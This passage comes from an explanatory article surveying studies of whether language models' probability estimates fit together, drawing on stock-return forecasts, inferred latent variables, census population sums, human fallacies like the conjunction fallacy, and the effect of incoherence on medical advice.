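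In one unusually incoherent case, a model gave 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to one or the other. The two parts add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the probability given to the whole. An opponent can buy a ticket on each part and sell a ticket on the whole, where each winning ticket pays a third of a unit. The purchases cost 0.2611 and the sale brings in 0.2722. If the return lands in either range, the opponent collects a third of a unit on one ticket and pays out the same on another. If it lands elsewhere, no ticket pays, so the opponent keeps 0.0111 in both cases.

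The three probabilities equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. The prompt lists 60 past returns, so the model probably counted how many fell in each range, and it must have miscounted at least once.

Most cases were milder. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, had an average arbitrage profit of 0.0021, so changing each of its 14 answers by no more than about 0.2 percentage points would typically make them coherent. Rounding to four decimals explains at most 0.00005 of this profit. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Because the measure can be calculated without knowing outcomes, Andrews and Sarkar could also ask about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead. The profit on these questions was between 0.007 and 0.008, three to four times as high.

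GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models. The least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2, whose average profit of 0.1994 was about a hundred times that of GPT-OSS-120B. Making its answers coherent typically required changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. The other 13 models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6, fell in between, so newer models were not always more coherent than older ones. Each model ran at its provider's default reasoning setting, and differences in those settings may explain part of the spread.

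The models differed much less in accuracy. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, Andrews and Sarkar could reliably tell apart 101 by arbitrage profit but only 32 by Brier score. The two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean the same order. (Some of the newer models may have seen these share prices in training, which would flatter their Brier scores.)

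Part of the correlation is unavoidable, because incoherence itself reduces accuracy. For 14 answers with an arbitrage profit of 0.1994, replacing them with the nearest coherent set would lower the squared error by at least 0.0028 per answer, about a seventh of the gap between the best and worst Brier scores.

Incoherence rose when the questions linked two stocks or two days. In one version, GPT-OSS-120B saw the past returns of two stocks and answered 16 extra questions about combinations of returns, such as a small fall in the first stock together with a large rise in the second. These questions raised the average profit by 0.0024, which is more than the baseline profit. But extra questions can never lower this measure of incoherence, so the comparison doesn't show whether the links or just the number of questions caused the increase.

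Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets of eight questions. Each set contained the four ranges for the first stock and four combinations. In the "dispersed" sets, each combination involved a different range of the first stock, so its probability only had to be no higher than that range's. In the "linked" sets, all four combinations involved the same range, say a small fall, and their probabilities had to add up to the probability of a small fall. The profit was higher for the linked sets, by 0.001 with two stocks and by 0.002 in a similar test with two days. This does not necessarily mean that the model handles linked events worse, because an equation is harder to satisfy than an upper limit. If all of the model's answers were slightly off, the linked sets would expose more of the error.

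### The effect of the prompt

The remaining experiments kept the 14 events but varied the context in which the questions were asked. Putting all 14 questions in one prompt helped most, reducing the arbitrage profit almost to rounding error. Asking about an event and its complement together also helped. Asking about two more loosely related events together made the answers less coherent than asking about each alone, so the benefit seems to come from putting closely related questions in the same prompt. GPT-OSS-120B can therefore give nearly coherent forecasts for these events, but it doesn't do so when the questions are asked separately.

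Asking the same question several times and averaging the answers helped only a little. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five attempts 95% of the time, so there was little random variation for averaging to remove. The prompt was identical each time, so this result doesn't show how the model would respond to a rewording.

Andrews and Sarkar also varied the information in the prompt. Stating how many of the 60 past returns fell in each range lowered the arbitrage profit, as one would expect if miscounting was part of the problem. Instructing the model to do the counting itself and then apply its judgment raised the profit a lot. Naming the company raised it slightly, and adding a news headline about the company raised it much more. The extra information made the forecasts less consistent with one another, even though a relevant headline should help a forecaster.

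Irrelevant remarks had a similar effect. The researchers inserted one of seven notes from the user before the question. Answers were significantly less coherent after "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" and after a note that the user had drunk coffee that morning. In the worst cases, incoherence increased about tenfold. The two most damaging notes were "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and one in which the user admits to knowing little about forecasting but has a gut feeling that "the probability is around 70%".

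The model's response to the gut feeling is weaker evidence against it than its response to the phone battery. In one session "the probability" refers to the stock rising, and in another it refers to the stock not rising. If the model treats the user's hunch as a small piece of evidence, it will move both answers towards 70%, and they will then add up to more than 1. Neither answer would be unreasonable given what its session contained. This defence doesn't apply to the phone battery, because its charge is not evidence about any stock.

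All of these results concern scaled stock returns, and nearly all the experiments with different prompts used GPT-OSS-120B. Andrews and Sarkar chose that model because it looked unusually coherent in earlier trials on other data. It is unclear whether a stray remark would affect other models as much, or whether the 15 models would rank in the same order under a different prompt.

### Inferring something the prompt does not state

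Forecasting from 60 listed returns can require little more than counting. Potash set a harder task, in which the model must first infer a latent variable, meaning something unstated that the evidence bears on. He was interested in the law of total probability because Scientist AI, a system proposed by the research organisation LawZero, depends on a model that satisfies it.

One of his items is about whether an invented textile plant will close by the end of the year. According to the prompt, 30% of such claims are true, and every news source is either careful (correct 85% of the time) or careless (correct 55% of the time). The prompt also gives the track records of three sources and what each reports about the plant. The latent variable is whether one source, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful. In five separate sessions, Potash asked for the probability that the plant closes, the probabilities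 that the Gazette is careful and that it is careless, and the probability of closure in each of those two cases.

The correct answers fit together: 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. The first term is the probability that the Gazette is careful times the probability of closure if it is, the second is the same for a careless Gazette, and 0.307 is the probability of closure. To measure how far a model is from satisfying this, Potash compares its direct answer with the one rebuilt from its other answers, in log-odds:

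r = log-odds of P(X) − log-odds of Σ P(z) × P(X given z)

He calls r the residual. If a model gave 0.40 for closure and got all the other answers right, its residual would be 0.41. A positive residual means the direct answer is higher than the rebuilt one. Answers of 0 and 1 have infinite log-odds, so he treats anything below 0.01 as 0.01 and anything above 0.99 as 0.99.

To separate persistent incoherence from noise, Potash asked 60 of his items in three wordings. He first works out how much the residual varies between the wordings of each item and averages this variance over all items, which gives σ². He then takes each item's average residual over the three wordings and combines them:

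(persistent residual)² = average of (item's average residual)² − σ²/3

The subtraction is needed because averaging three noisy values removes only two thirds of the noise variance. Without it, a model whose answers were unstable but coherent on average would appear to have a lasting inconsistency.

The table shows the results for the seven models. The average gap covers 90 items, each in its first wording. An asterisk marks persistent incoherence that chance is unlikely to explain.

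| Model | Average gap (log-odds) | Average gap (percentage points) | Persistent residual | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08* | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27* | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 7,200 |
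| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28* | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 (Z.ai) | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35* | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The differences between the top two models and among the bottom three are too small to be meaningful. GLM and Gemini have the same average gap in log-odds, but GLM's residuals mostly scatter around zero as the wording changes, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's residuals stay away from zero on the same items across wordings. DeepSeek V4-Pro is almost exactly coherent on most items and consistently incoherent on a few. Its persistent residual is larger than its average gap because squaring gives those few items more weight. These estimates are rough because they come from only 57 items. For Claude Opus 5.5, the data are compatible with a persistent residual anywhere from 0 to 0.14.

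The models were much less consistent on some kinds of item than on others. When the prompt stated every number for an invented machine fault or a set of news sources, no model had an average gap above 0.055. Replacing the numbers with words such as "usually" did little harm in the fault-finding items, where six of the seven models stayed at 0.11 or below. The hardest items combined verbal descriptions with claims that are true only if all of their several connected parts are true. Potash built these items from HoVer, a collection of claims for testing fact-checkers, and replaced the real names with invented ones so that models couldn't answer from memory. On the verbal version, GPT-6.1 Sol had an average gap of 0.16, Gemini 0.64 and Haiku 0.80. Near the middle of the scale, a gap of 0.80 is the difference between 50% and 69%.

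Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its rebuilt ones, while Gemini's tended to be lower. For both models, most of the incoherence varied from item to item, so no single correction would remove it.

Some of Potash's items tested whether models can distinguish what happened from what would happen under an intervention. In one, technicians had chosen which batteries to charge slowly, and batteries from the newer production line held their charge differently from those from the older line. DeepSeek V4-Pro gave 0.6735 as the chance that a battery would keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly, but that is the share that kept their capacity among the batteries the technicians had chosen to charge slowly. Adjusting for the production line gives 0.605, and DeepSeek had correctly answered every question needed for that adjustment. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging in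 this item. Apart from this item, direct and rebuilt answers to such questions agreed almost perfectly in all seven models.

The models also did well on the simplest rule, that the probabilities of all the possible states must add up to 1. When Potash asked separately about each possible state of the latent variable, the total was typically within 0.02 of 1. This is far better than the results of Freedman and Toni, whose models were older and whose claims left much more room for opinion. The size of the violation also depends on how the probabilities are obtained. Using the same questions for Qwen3.8-27B, Li and colleagues measured a violation for statements and their negations of 0.122 when the model wrote a probability and 0.293 when they read its token probabilities instead.

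Potash knew the correct answer to every item, so he could check accuracy as well as coherence, and in all seven models the incoherent answers were also less accurate. When the residual was above 0.5 in absolute value, the direct answer was on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as when the residual was below 0.1. Part of this link is unavoidable, because when two answers to the same question differ a lot, at least one of them must be far from the truth.

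### The whole or the sum of its parts

When a direct answer and a rebuilt one disagree, neither is reliably closer to the truth in Potash's data. The rebuilt answer was closer for 39% to 49% of items, depending on the model. Among items with large residuals, it was closer 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% for Haiku.

*Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* (Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues, 2026) studied the same rule using human populations. Suppose a model estimates that 50% of adults support a policy, and in separate prompts estimates 70% for those under 50 and 40% for those over 50. If the two age groups are equally large, the separate estimates imply 55% overall, which conflicts with the first estimate. Wolf and colleagues split a population in two, kept splitting each part into finer subgroups, and compared the totals implied by each level. They found widespread violations in leading models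 across several subject areas.

Wolf and colleagues made a detailed study of persona prompting, where the prompt describes a kind of person. Combining a model's estimates for narrow subgroups often gave totals closer to data from real people than the model's direct estimates for the whole population. They call this the macro fallacy, and conclude that the models contain information about subgroups that their direct estimates don't reliably reflect.

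Jang and colleagues got the opposite result with 24 Pew Research Center survey questions. They compared two ways of predicting how Americans had answered. In one, the model described the split of answers directly. In the other, it answered 100 times in the role of different people, and they counted the answers. The direct description was closer to the survey for all three open models they tested. For the model with the largest difference, the error was 0.202 for the direct description and 0.362 for the count, where 0 is a perfect match.

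The two results may be compatible. The personas usually gave the same answer every time, much as GPT-4o always chose option A in the earlier experiment, so a policy with 60% support in a group can appear to have 100%. Wolf and colleagues combine estimates for each subgroup, which can preserve the 60% figure.

The better route can also depend on the model. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) tested two decision models, which choose from a list of options and return a probability for each one instead of writing text. In one task, the model had to work out what a customer wants. It could choose directly among 150 specific requests, or it could give probabilities for ten broad topics and then for the requests within each topic. In the second case, Joy multiplied each topic's probability by the probabilities of the requests within it.

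The models' probabilities for broad topics didn't match the totals for the specific categories within them. For Jev, a commercial model, between 22% and 35% of the probability would have had to move to another category to make them match, depending on the data set. For Laya, a small open model, it was between 42% and 69%. Choosing a topic first and then a category within it lowered Jev's accuracy on customer requests by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3. Jev's accuracy also fell and Laya's also rose on two other data sets. Laya's documentation warns about long lists of options, which may be why shorter lists helped it so much.

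### Calculation and judgment

The strongest evidence that a model's success in one test may not carry over to another comes from population counts. The US Census divides counties into tracts and tracts into block groups, so a tract's population is the sum of its block groups' populations. Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026), in *Same Place, Different Answer*, asked models to estimate these populations for parts of Chicago and its suburbs, one area per prompt. The numbers are counts, not probabilities, but the test has the same form.

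The sum of GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates for the block groups in a tract differed from its estimate for the whole tract by a median of 12.0%. For Grok 4.7, the median was 12.6%. In the worst tracts, the block-group sums exceeded the tract estimates by 42% and 78%. Shah and colleagues averaged three runs and calculated that a coherent model with the same random variation would have differed by only about 5% or 6%. Some tracts contain just one block group, so the two terms refer to the same area. In a larger test with three model settings, estimates for those areas were 17% to 29% lower when the prompt used "block group" instead of "tract".

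GPT-6.1 Sol had been the most coherent of the seven models in Potash's test. The results probably differ because Potash's prompts often contain everything needed to calculate the answer, and two correct answers always agree. Nobody can calculate the population of a Chicago neighbourhood from its name, location and area, so the model has to make a judgment each time. Answers that could be calculated were also more stable. GPT-OSS-120B nearly always gave the same answer when it had 60 returns to count, while in the census test, two runs of the same question typically gave estimates 12% to 14% apart.

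This would also explain why Andrews and Sarkar saw more incoherence when the prompt included a company name and a headline, since these lead the model to judge things that the 60 returns don't settle. Asking a chatbot whether a job application will succeed also calls for judgment. Answers to such questions are therefore probably less consistent than the very small gaps in the stock and textile-plant tests suggest, though a direct comparison would require testing the same models on both kinds of question.

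As with the stock forecasts, the estimates agreed when the related questions were asked together. When a prompt listed a tract with all its block groups, the block group estimates added up to the tract's total, even though the prompt didn't ask for that. But the block group estimates usually became less accurate. A model can make the numbers add up by adjusting the block group estimates to fit an inaccurate total, so consistency within a single prompt doesn't guarantee that each estimate has improved.

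### Does longer reasoning help?

Potash found no sign that models become more consistent when they reason for longer before answering. The two most coherent models in his table reasoned the least, using 400 to 500 tokens per answer, while Grok, Gemini and GLM used about ten times as many or more and were less coherent. Those models differ in many other ways, so he also compared three wordings of the same question within each model. The length of the reasoning was almost uncorrelated with the size of the residuals, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.13.

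Shah and colleagues varied how much GPT-6.1 Sol reasoned and found that more effort did not make its separate answers fit together any better. The median mismatch was 12.0% at low effort, 12.6% at medium and 13.4% at high. Its answers did become more repeatable, with the typical difference between two runs on the same tract falling from 12.0% to 8.5%.

Freedman and Toni also added "Let's think step by step" to their prompt. The share of claims and negations that missed by more than 0.10 rose from 72.1% to 72.7%. But the prompt still told the model to reply with only a number, so the older models may have done little extra reasoning. The two newer studies are better evidence, and in both the model worked on each question without seeing its answers to the others.

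## Why do a model's probabilities fail to fit together, and is that a fault?

People also give probabilities that can't all be right. In the best-known example, published by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1983, people read a description of a woman called Linda who fits the stereotype of a feminist. They then judged it more likely that Linda was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) notes that this error, called the conjunction fallacy, persists when researchers reword the task to prevent misunderstandings. People also commit the disjunction fallacy, giving "A or B" a lower probability than A alone.

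Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so they could have picked up the same errors. Evidence from 2024 suggested that they had, but this explanation fits newer models much less well.

### Human-like errors in older models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England in 2025 (such as "rainy" and "cold") and half about politics and society. For each pair they asked for the probability of each event, of both, of at least one, and of each without the other. They then combined the answers into sums that come to zero for any coherent forecaster, such as these two:

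- P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)
- P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

The first sum adds two answers and subtracts two, and in people, sums like this average about zero. The second adds two and subtracts one, and in people it comes out positive. Sums with two more additions than subtractions are about twice as far off. All four models showed the same pattern, though the larger models deviated less.

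If the errors were equally likely to be too high or too low, each of these sums would average zero. Something must therefore push the answers in a particular direction.

### Noise or caution?

One explanation is random error in memory. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) models people as estimating a probability by recalling past episodes and counting those in which the event happened, but misreading each episode with a small probability d. If the event's true probability is p, the average estimate is p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d, which equals p + d − 2dp. The errors pull this average towards 0.5. It is too high for rare events, because there are more non-events to mistake for events than the reverse, and too low for common events, because there are fewer.

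*The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) proposes a model that produces the same pull without any misreading. Suppose someone at a village fair wonders how likely they are to knock a coconut off its stick, and can recall only one throw, which succeeded. Going by frequency alone, they would conclude that every throw succeeds. The model instead adds b imaginary successes and b imaginary failures to the count. With b = 1, the estimate is (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), or two thirds. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if they start out thinking that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If that assumption is right, the adjustment reduces the expected squared error after one throw from 0.167 to 0.056.

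An event with probability p turns up in N·p of N recalled or imagined cases on average, so the average stated probability is

(N·p + b) / (N + 2b)

This is p multiplied by N / (N + 2b), plus a constant, b / (N + 2b). The multiplier and the constant are the same for every event. When we add and subtract the answers, the terms containing the true probabilities cancel because those probabilities are coherent. This leaves one constant for each answer added, minus one for each answer subtracted. The constants also cancel in the first sum above, but one remains in the second. With N = 10 and b = 1, it equals 1/12, or about 0.083.

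The Leeds example shows this in numbers, with A as rain and B as a late train:

| Event | Probability | Average answer from the sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.40 | 0.417 |
| Late train | 0.32 | 0.350 |
| Rain and a late train | 0.20 | 0.250 |
| Rain or a late train | 0.52 | 0.517 |
| Late train in dry weather | 0.12 | 0.183 |

The first sum is 0.417 + 0.350 − 0.250 − 0.517 = 0, and the second is 0.417 + 0.183 − 0.517 = 0.083.

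The sampler is incoherent because it starts every question at 0.5. Before recalling any cases, it would give 0.5 to rain with a late train, 0.5 to rain with a punctual train, and 0.5 to rain, which no probability distribution allows. A sampler that instead spread the imaginary cases over the four combinations of weather and train would be cautious and, on average, coherent.

Pulling every answer with the same strength can't by itself make the average answer for "A and B" higher than the average for A, because it doesn't change their order. Random variation can still produce the conjunction fallacy in single answers, especially if the two probabilities are close. The fallacy can also appear on average if people recall fewer cases for more complicated events. Suppose A has probability 0.10 and "A and B" has probability 0.08. With b = 1, recalling ten cases for A gives an average answer of 0.167,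 while recalling five for "A and B" gives 0.200.

The two explanations make identical average predictions for all these events when d = b / (N + 2b). Zhu and colleagues distinguish them in people by looking at conditional probabilities and at the spread of repeated answers. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their data from language models don't clearly favour either. They prefer the Bayesian Sampler because, under certain assumptions, predicting the next word amounts to Bayesian inference about the process that produced the text. This is a weak reason, since anything that pulls answers towards 0.5 would produce the same pattern. Zhu and Griffiths point out that answering 0.5 to every question would also produce it.

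### The pattern in newer models

Imannezhad and colleagues compared GPT-5 with 553 Americans from an earlier study. Shortly before the 2020 presidential election, each person had answered 78 questions about Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's chances in three states, including combinations such as "Biden wins Ohio and Missouri". The researchers put the same questions to GPT-5 in 553 runs, each time telling it to answer as someone with one participant's age, gender, education and home state.

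| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" answers with a conjunction fallacy | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "A or B" answers with a disjunction fallacy | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Average distance from 1, Biden and Trump in one state | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average distance from 1, all four results in two states | 1.250 | 0.001 |

The last row adds the probabilities that Trump wins both states, that Biden wins both, and that they split the states either way, which should total 1. Someone who answered 0.5 to all four would be off by 1, and people were off by even more on average. A pull towards 0.5 would also raise GPT-5's total above 1, but there is almost no sign of that. This counts against Zhu and Griffiths's suggestion that the human pattern is inherent in models that learn by predicting the next word.

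GPT-5's answers contained even fewer fallacies when the questions were about unnamed candidates in 2028 than when they were about the 2020 election, so having learned who won in 2020 doesn't explain its low error rates.

A more serious problem is that GPT-5 could see some of its earlier answers. To imitate human working memory, the researchers included its seven most recent questions and answers in each prompt. The six questions about single states came first. If GPT-5 had already estimated Biden's chance in Ohio, that number was in the prompt when it was asked about Trump, and it only had to subtract. From the fourteenth question on, no single-state answer remained in the prompt, which may be why some conjunction fallacies survived. The researchers expected the length of this memory to matter little, but didn't vary it. The comparison with people is still reasonable, because they also answered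 the six questions in one block. But it is weak evidence of how well GPT-5's answers would agree across separate chats.

GPT-5's two kinds of fallacy rose and fell together across the runs, with a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.03 in people. Imannezhad and colleagues suggest that a single mechanism produces both. They liken it to an early "quantum" model of judgment, which uses mathematics from physics to describe how considering one event changes the judgment of the next. They concede that the low number of fallacies might also explain the correlation. A simpler possible explanation is that GPT-5's answers obey P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B). In that case, "A and B" exceeds A exactly when "A or B" falls below B, so the two fallacies must occur in pairs.

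Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities without writing text, partly shows the human pattern. Li and colleagues gave it 160 items to which exactly one of three labels applied, so consistent probabilities for single labels would average 0.333. Jev's averaged 0.380, so the probabilities of the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. A pull towards 0.5 strong enough to produce this would lower the average for statements of the form "the label is X or Y" from 0.667 to 0.620, and Jev's average was 0.624. But the same pull would also lower the average for "the label is not X" to 0.620, and Jev's average for those statements was 0.674.

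A pull towards 0.5 doesn't explain the results from some other models. It would push the total for three labels above 1, but when Li and colleagues read token probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B, the three labels added up to only 0.71. In Potash's test, Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to rate claims with several parts higher than its other answers implied, as in the conjunction fallacy, while Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to rate them lower.

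### Other causes

A model's probabilities may fail to fit together because its training text is contradictory. For example, people who ask "Is this supplement safe?" on one website may usually get the answer "yes", while people who ask "Is this supplement dangerous?" on another also usually get "yes". A model that predicts both websites correctly will assign a high probability to "yes" in both cases. In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained a new model on partly artificial text and controlled how incoherent the text was. The more incoherent the text was, the more incoherent the model's probabilities appeared to be. So contradictory text can probably cause the problem, but it is hard to say how much it contributes in commercial models, because their training text is too large to check for contradictions.

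A second candidate is that separate chats share no memory. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models about future events, such as whether a coming Spider-Man film will score at least 95% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. They tested three rules:

1. Two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability.
2. The probabilities in a complete list of outcomes should add up to 1.
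3. A narrower event should not be likelier than a broader one that contains it.

When each question had its own chat, almost every model broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios. When the questions shared one chat, violations fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4, an open model from Google. These figures count violations but don't measure their size. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting representation shared across chats.

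Missing memory can't be the whole explanation, though. A pocket calculator doesn't remember earlier sums, yet its answers always agree. In Potash's test, the models' answers also agreed closely across separate sessions on the simpler items that stated every number, such as those about an invented machine fault. Separate chats prevent a model from repairing a mismatch, but something else must cause it. Asking the questions together doesn't always help either. When Li and colleagues sent Jev ten related questions in one request, the sum of its probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, the same as with separate requests. Presumably Jev can't use one answer when it produces the next, but its developer hasn't published how it works.

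The third possible explanation is that training usually scores answers one at a time, so the score doesn't depend on whether two answers agree. A model that learned the best possible probability for every question would still be coherent, but real models make errors, and this kind of scoring doesn't make those errors consistent with each other. Jev provides suggestive evidence. Its developer trained it to give calibrated probabilities, yet its mismatches between statements and negations were about five times as large as random variation between repeated answers would produce, and the probabilities it gave its three labels added up to more than 1 on 159 of 160 items. A proper test would compare Jev with an otherwise identical model whose training rewarded agreement, but nobody has done this.

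These causes can operate together, and their importance probably varies between models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro's answers conflicted in Potash's test, the largest errors were usually in its probabilities for the latent variable, whereas Gemini's were more often in its direct answers.

### Can a language model be irrational?

Hofweber and colleagues ask whether incoherence in a language model is a failure of rationality. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because standards of rationality apply to people and contradictory beliefs violate them. A toaster is "arational" because no such standards apply to it.

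One argument is that coherence is a requirement on beliefs, and that a belief, unlike other mental states, is defective if it is false. It is a mistake to believe that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't, but not to imagine it. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text succeed or fail by how well they predict text, so a false picture of the world is not a defect if it predicts the text better. On this view, such a model has no beliefs, and requiring it to be coherent when its training text is not would work against the task it was built for.

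Chatbots also go through further training in which people rate their answers, partly for truthfulness. Hofweber and colleagues think this can give a model's internal states the aim of being true, which would make them beliefs. The accuracy argument for coherence would then apply to the model as it does to people.

This also requires them to define a model's credence in a claim p. They take the question "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of every way of saying yes, and divide by the total probability of saying yes or no. If a model gives 0.45 to "yes" and its equivalents, 0.15 to "no" and its equivalents, and 0.40 to evasive replies, its credence is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. This definition allows a model's credences in a claim and its negation to add up to something other than 1, though they think a rational model's should add up to 1.

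Critics can challenge several of these steps. Hofweber and colleagues admit that human raters reward what they believe to be true, which may not be close enough to the truth. They also acknowledge that a chatbot is still a product of its original training. When it gives contradictory answers, it is hard to tell whether it is failing to be rational or succeeding at modelling contradictory text.

It is also unclear which numbers should count as a model's credences. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to 0.74 on average, while the probabilities it wrote out added up to 1.05. The total should be 1, so the model seems to assign too little probability overall by the first measure and slightly too much by the second.

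We arguably don't need to settle whether a model has beliefs before calling its incoherence a fault, because people act on the probabilities it gives them. A thermometer has no beliefs, but it is faulty if it shows 20 on the Celsius scale and 80 on the Fahrenheit scale, because 20°C is 68°F. Li and colleagues point out that when software acts on an incoherent model's probabilities, its behavior can depend on whether someone phrased the question positively or negatively. The theorem that every incoherent set of probabilities is less accurate than some coherent set also holds whether or not the probabilities express beliefs, because it is about numbers and outcomes.

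This reply seems right for a product that presents its numbers as probabilities, but incoherence isn't a fault in every use of a language model. If a researcher wants to know how often people online answer "yes" to each of two opposite questions, 0.6 and 0.6 may both be correct.

The Bayesian Sampler suggests a different defence, that some incoherence is reasonable if it makes estimates more accurate when evidence is scarce. In the coconut example, the cautious estimates are incoherent but usually closer to the truth than the raw frequencies, which are coherent. The theorem still guarantees that another coherent set would be better than the cautious estimates. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (2022) reports that coherence and accuracy tend to go together in people. But making answers coherent requires the whole set, and someone who asks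 a chatbot a single question sees only one answer.

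## Can advice be relied on when the probabilities behind it conflict?

Suppose a treatment is worth giving if the chance that a patient has a certain disease is above 0.30. A doctor asks an AI adviser for that chance, gets 0.25, and doesn't treat. A colleague with the same patient record asks about the disease's three subtypes, which exclude one another and cover every case. The adviser gives 0.12, 0.10 and 0.13, which add up to 0.35, so the colleague treats. The decision depends on how the question was asked, and neither of them can tell this from their own reply, because each reply looks like an ordinary estimate.

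The damage depends on the benefits and harms that set the threshold. Suppose treating a patient who has the disease brings a benefit of 7 units, and treating one who doesn't causes a harm of 3. If the probability of disease is p, the expected gain from treating is 7p − 3(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0.30. The first doctor's decision not to treat loses 0.5 units on average if 0.35 is right, and the colleague's decision to treat loses the same amount if 0.25 is right. Both losses are small because the two options are almost equally good near the threshold. They grow if the right probability is far from both answers. If the threshold had been 0.10, both doctors would have treated and the conflict would have made no difference.

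An incoherence that looks minor can therefore still reverse the advice. The arbitrage profit here is only 0.025, because raising the direct answer by 0.025 and lowering each of the three subtype answers by the same amount would make all four coherent.

People's probability judgments are often inconsistent in the same direction. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes that researchers have long known people judge an event more probable when its sub-events are spelled out than when it is described as a whole.

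A change of advice doesn't always mean that the probabilities conflict. Joy gives an arithmetical example that can also be put in medical terms. A patient has either a heart problem, with probability 0.55, or a lung problem, with probability 0.45. The most likely heart disease has a probability of 0.51 given a heart problem, and the most likely lung disease has a probability of 0.90 given a lung problem. A doctor who first settles on the heart and then picks the most likely heart disease chooses a diagnosis with an overall probability of about 0.28 (0.55 × 0.51). The lung disease has an overall probability of about 0.41 (0.45 × 0.90). The probabilities are coherent, but the doctor made the mistake of choosing an organ before working out the overall probability of each disease.

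### Do stated probabilities explain a model's choices?

Many people ask an adviser what to do rather than asking for probabilities. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's stated probabilities explain its recommendations. They used four diagnostic problems: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and persistent crying in children. The first two used real patient data, and the other two used probability models built by a pediatric specialist. They presented 200 cases of each problem, five times each, to GPT-5 (at high and minimal reasoning settings), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The model gave the probability of the condition in one chat and chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer in a separate chat.

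Nobody knows how a model weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm, so the researchers couldn't compare its choices with a fixed threshold such as 0.30. Instead, they looked for patterns that should hold at any threshold.

One such pattern is that "yes" should not become rarer relative to "no" as the stated probability rises. Yamin and colleagues found no significant violation in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and setting. The exception was Llama on diabetes, where "yes" became rarer relative to "no" in half of the comparisons between lower and higher probabilities. Choices that involved deferring showed significant violations in eight combinations. GPT-5 at the high setting had no significant violations for any type of choice.

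Another test is whether the stated probability reflects everything the model has inferred about the disease. If it does, and two patients are both given a probability of 0.40 but only one is ill, the model should be no more likely to diagnose the disease in the ill patient than in the healthy one. In all 16 combinations, the model's choices contained some information about the true diagnosis that the stated probability did not. Knowing the true diagnosis reduced the error in predicting the model's choice by less than 1% in four combinations, but by 23% for DeepSeek on fever.

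Yamin and colleagues then added the patient's record to the prediction. The true diagnosis now improved the prediction less, but the improvement was still statistically significant in 12 combinations. They interpret this as remaining inconsistency, which is doubtful. The model saw only the record, so its choices can't contain information about the diagnosis that the record lacks. If the predictor made full use of the record, adding the diagnosis wouldn't improve it, however the model behaved. The improvement may therefore reflect the limits of the predictor.

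Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models are not fully rational, but that for many models and settings the deviation is mild. In those cases, a model's stated probability can be a useful guide to what it will recommend, if someone has checked this for the task at hand.

The researchers also compared each probability a model gave directly with one they calculated from its separate answers about an additional patient characteristic, using the law of total probability. The two usually differed by much more than they did for a simple statistical model trained on the true probabilities. Models whose choices fitted their stated probabilities well did not reliably do better on this test. A model can therefore base its choices on its stated probabilities even when those probabilities conflict, and its recommendation may then depend on which probability the question elicits.

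### The same risk in different words

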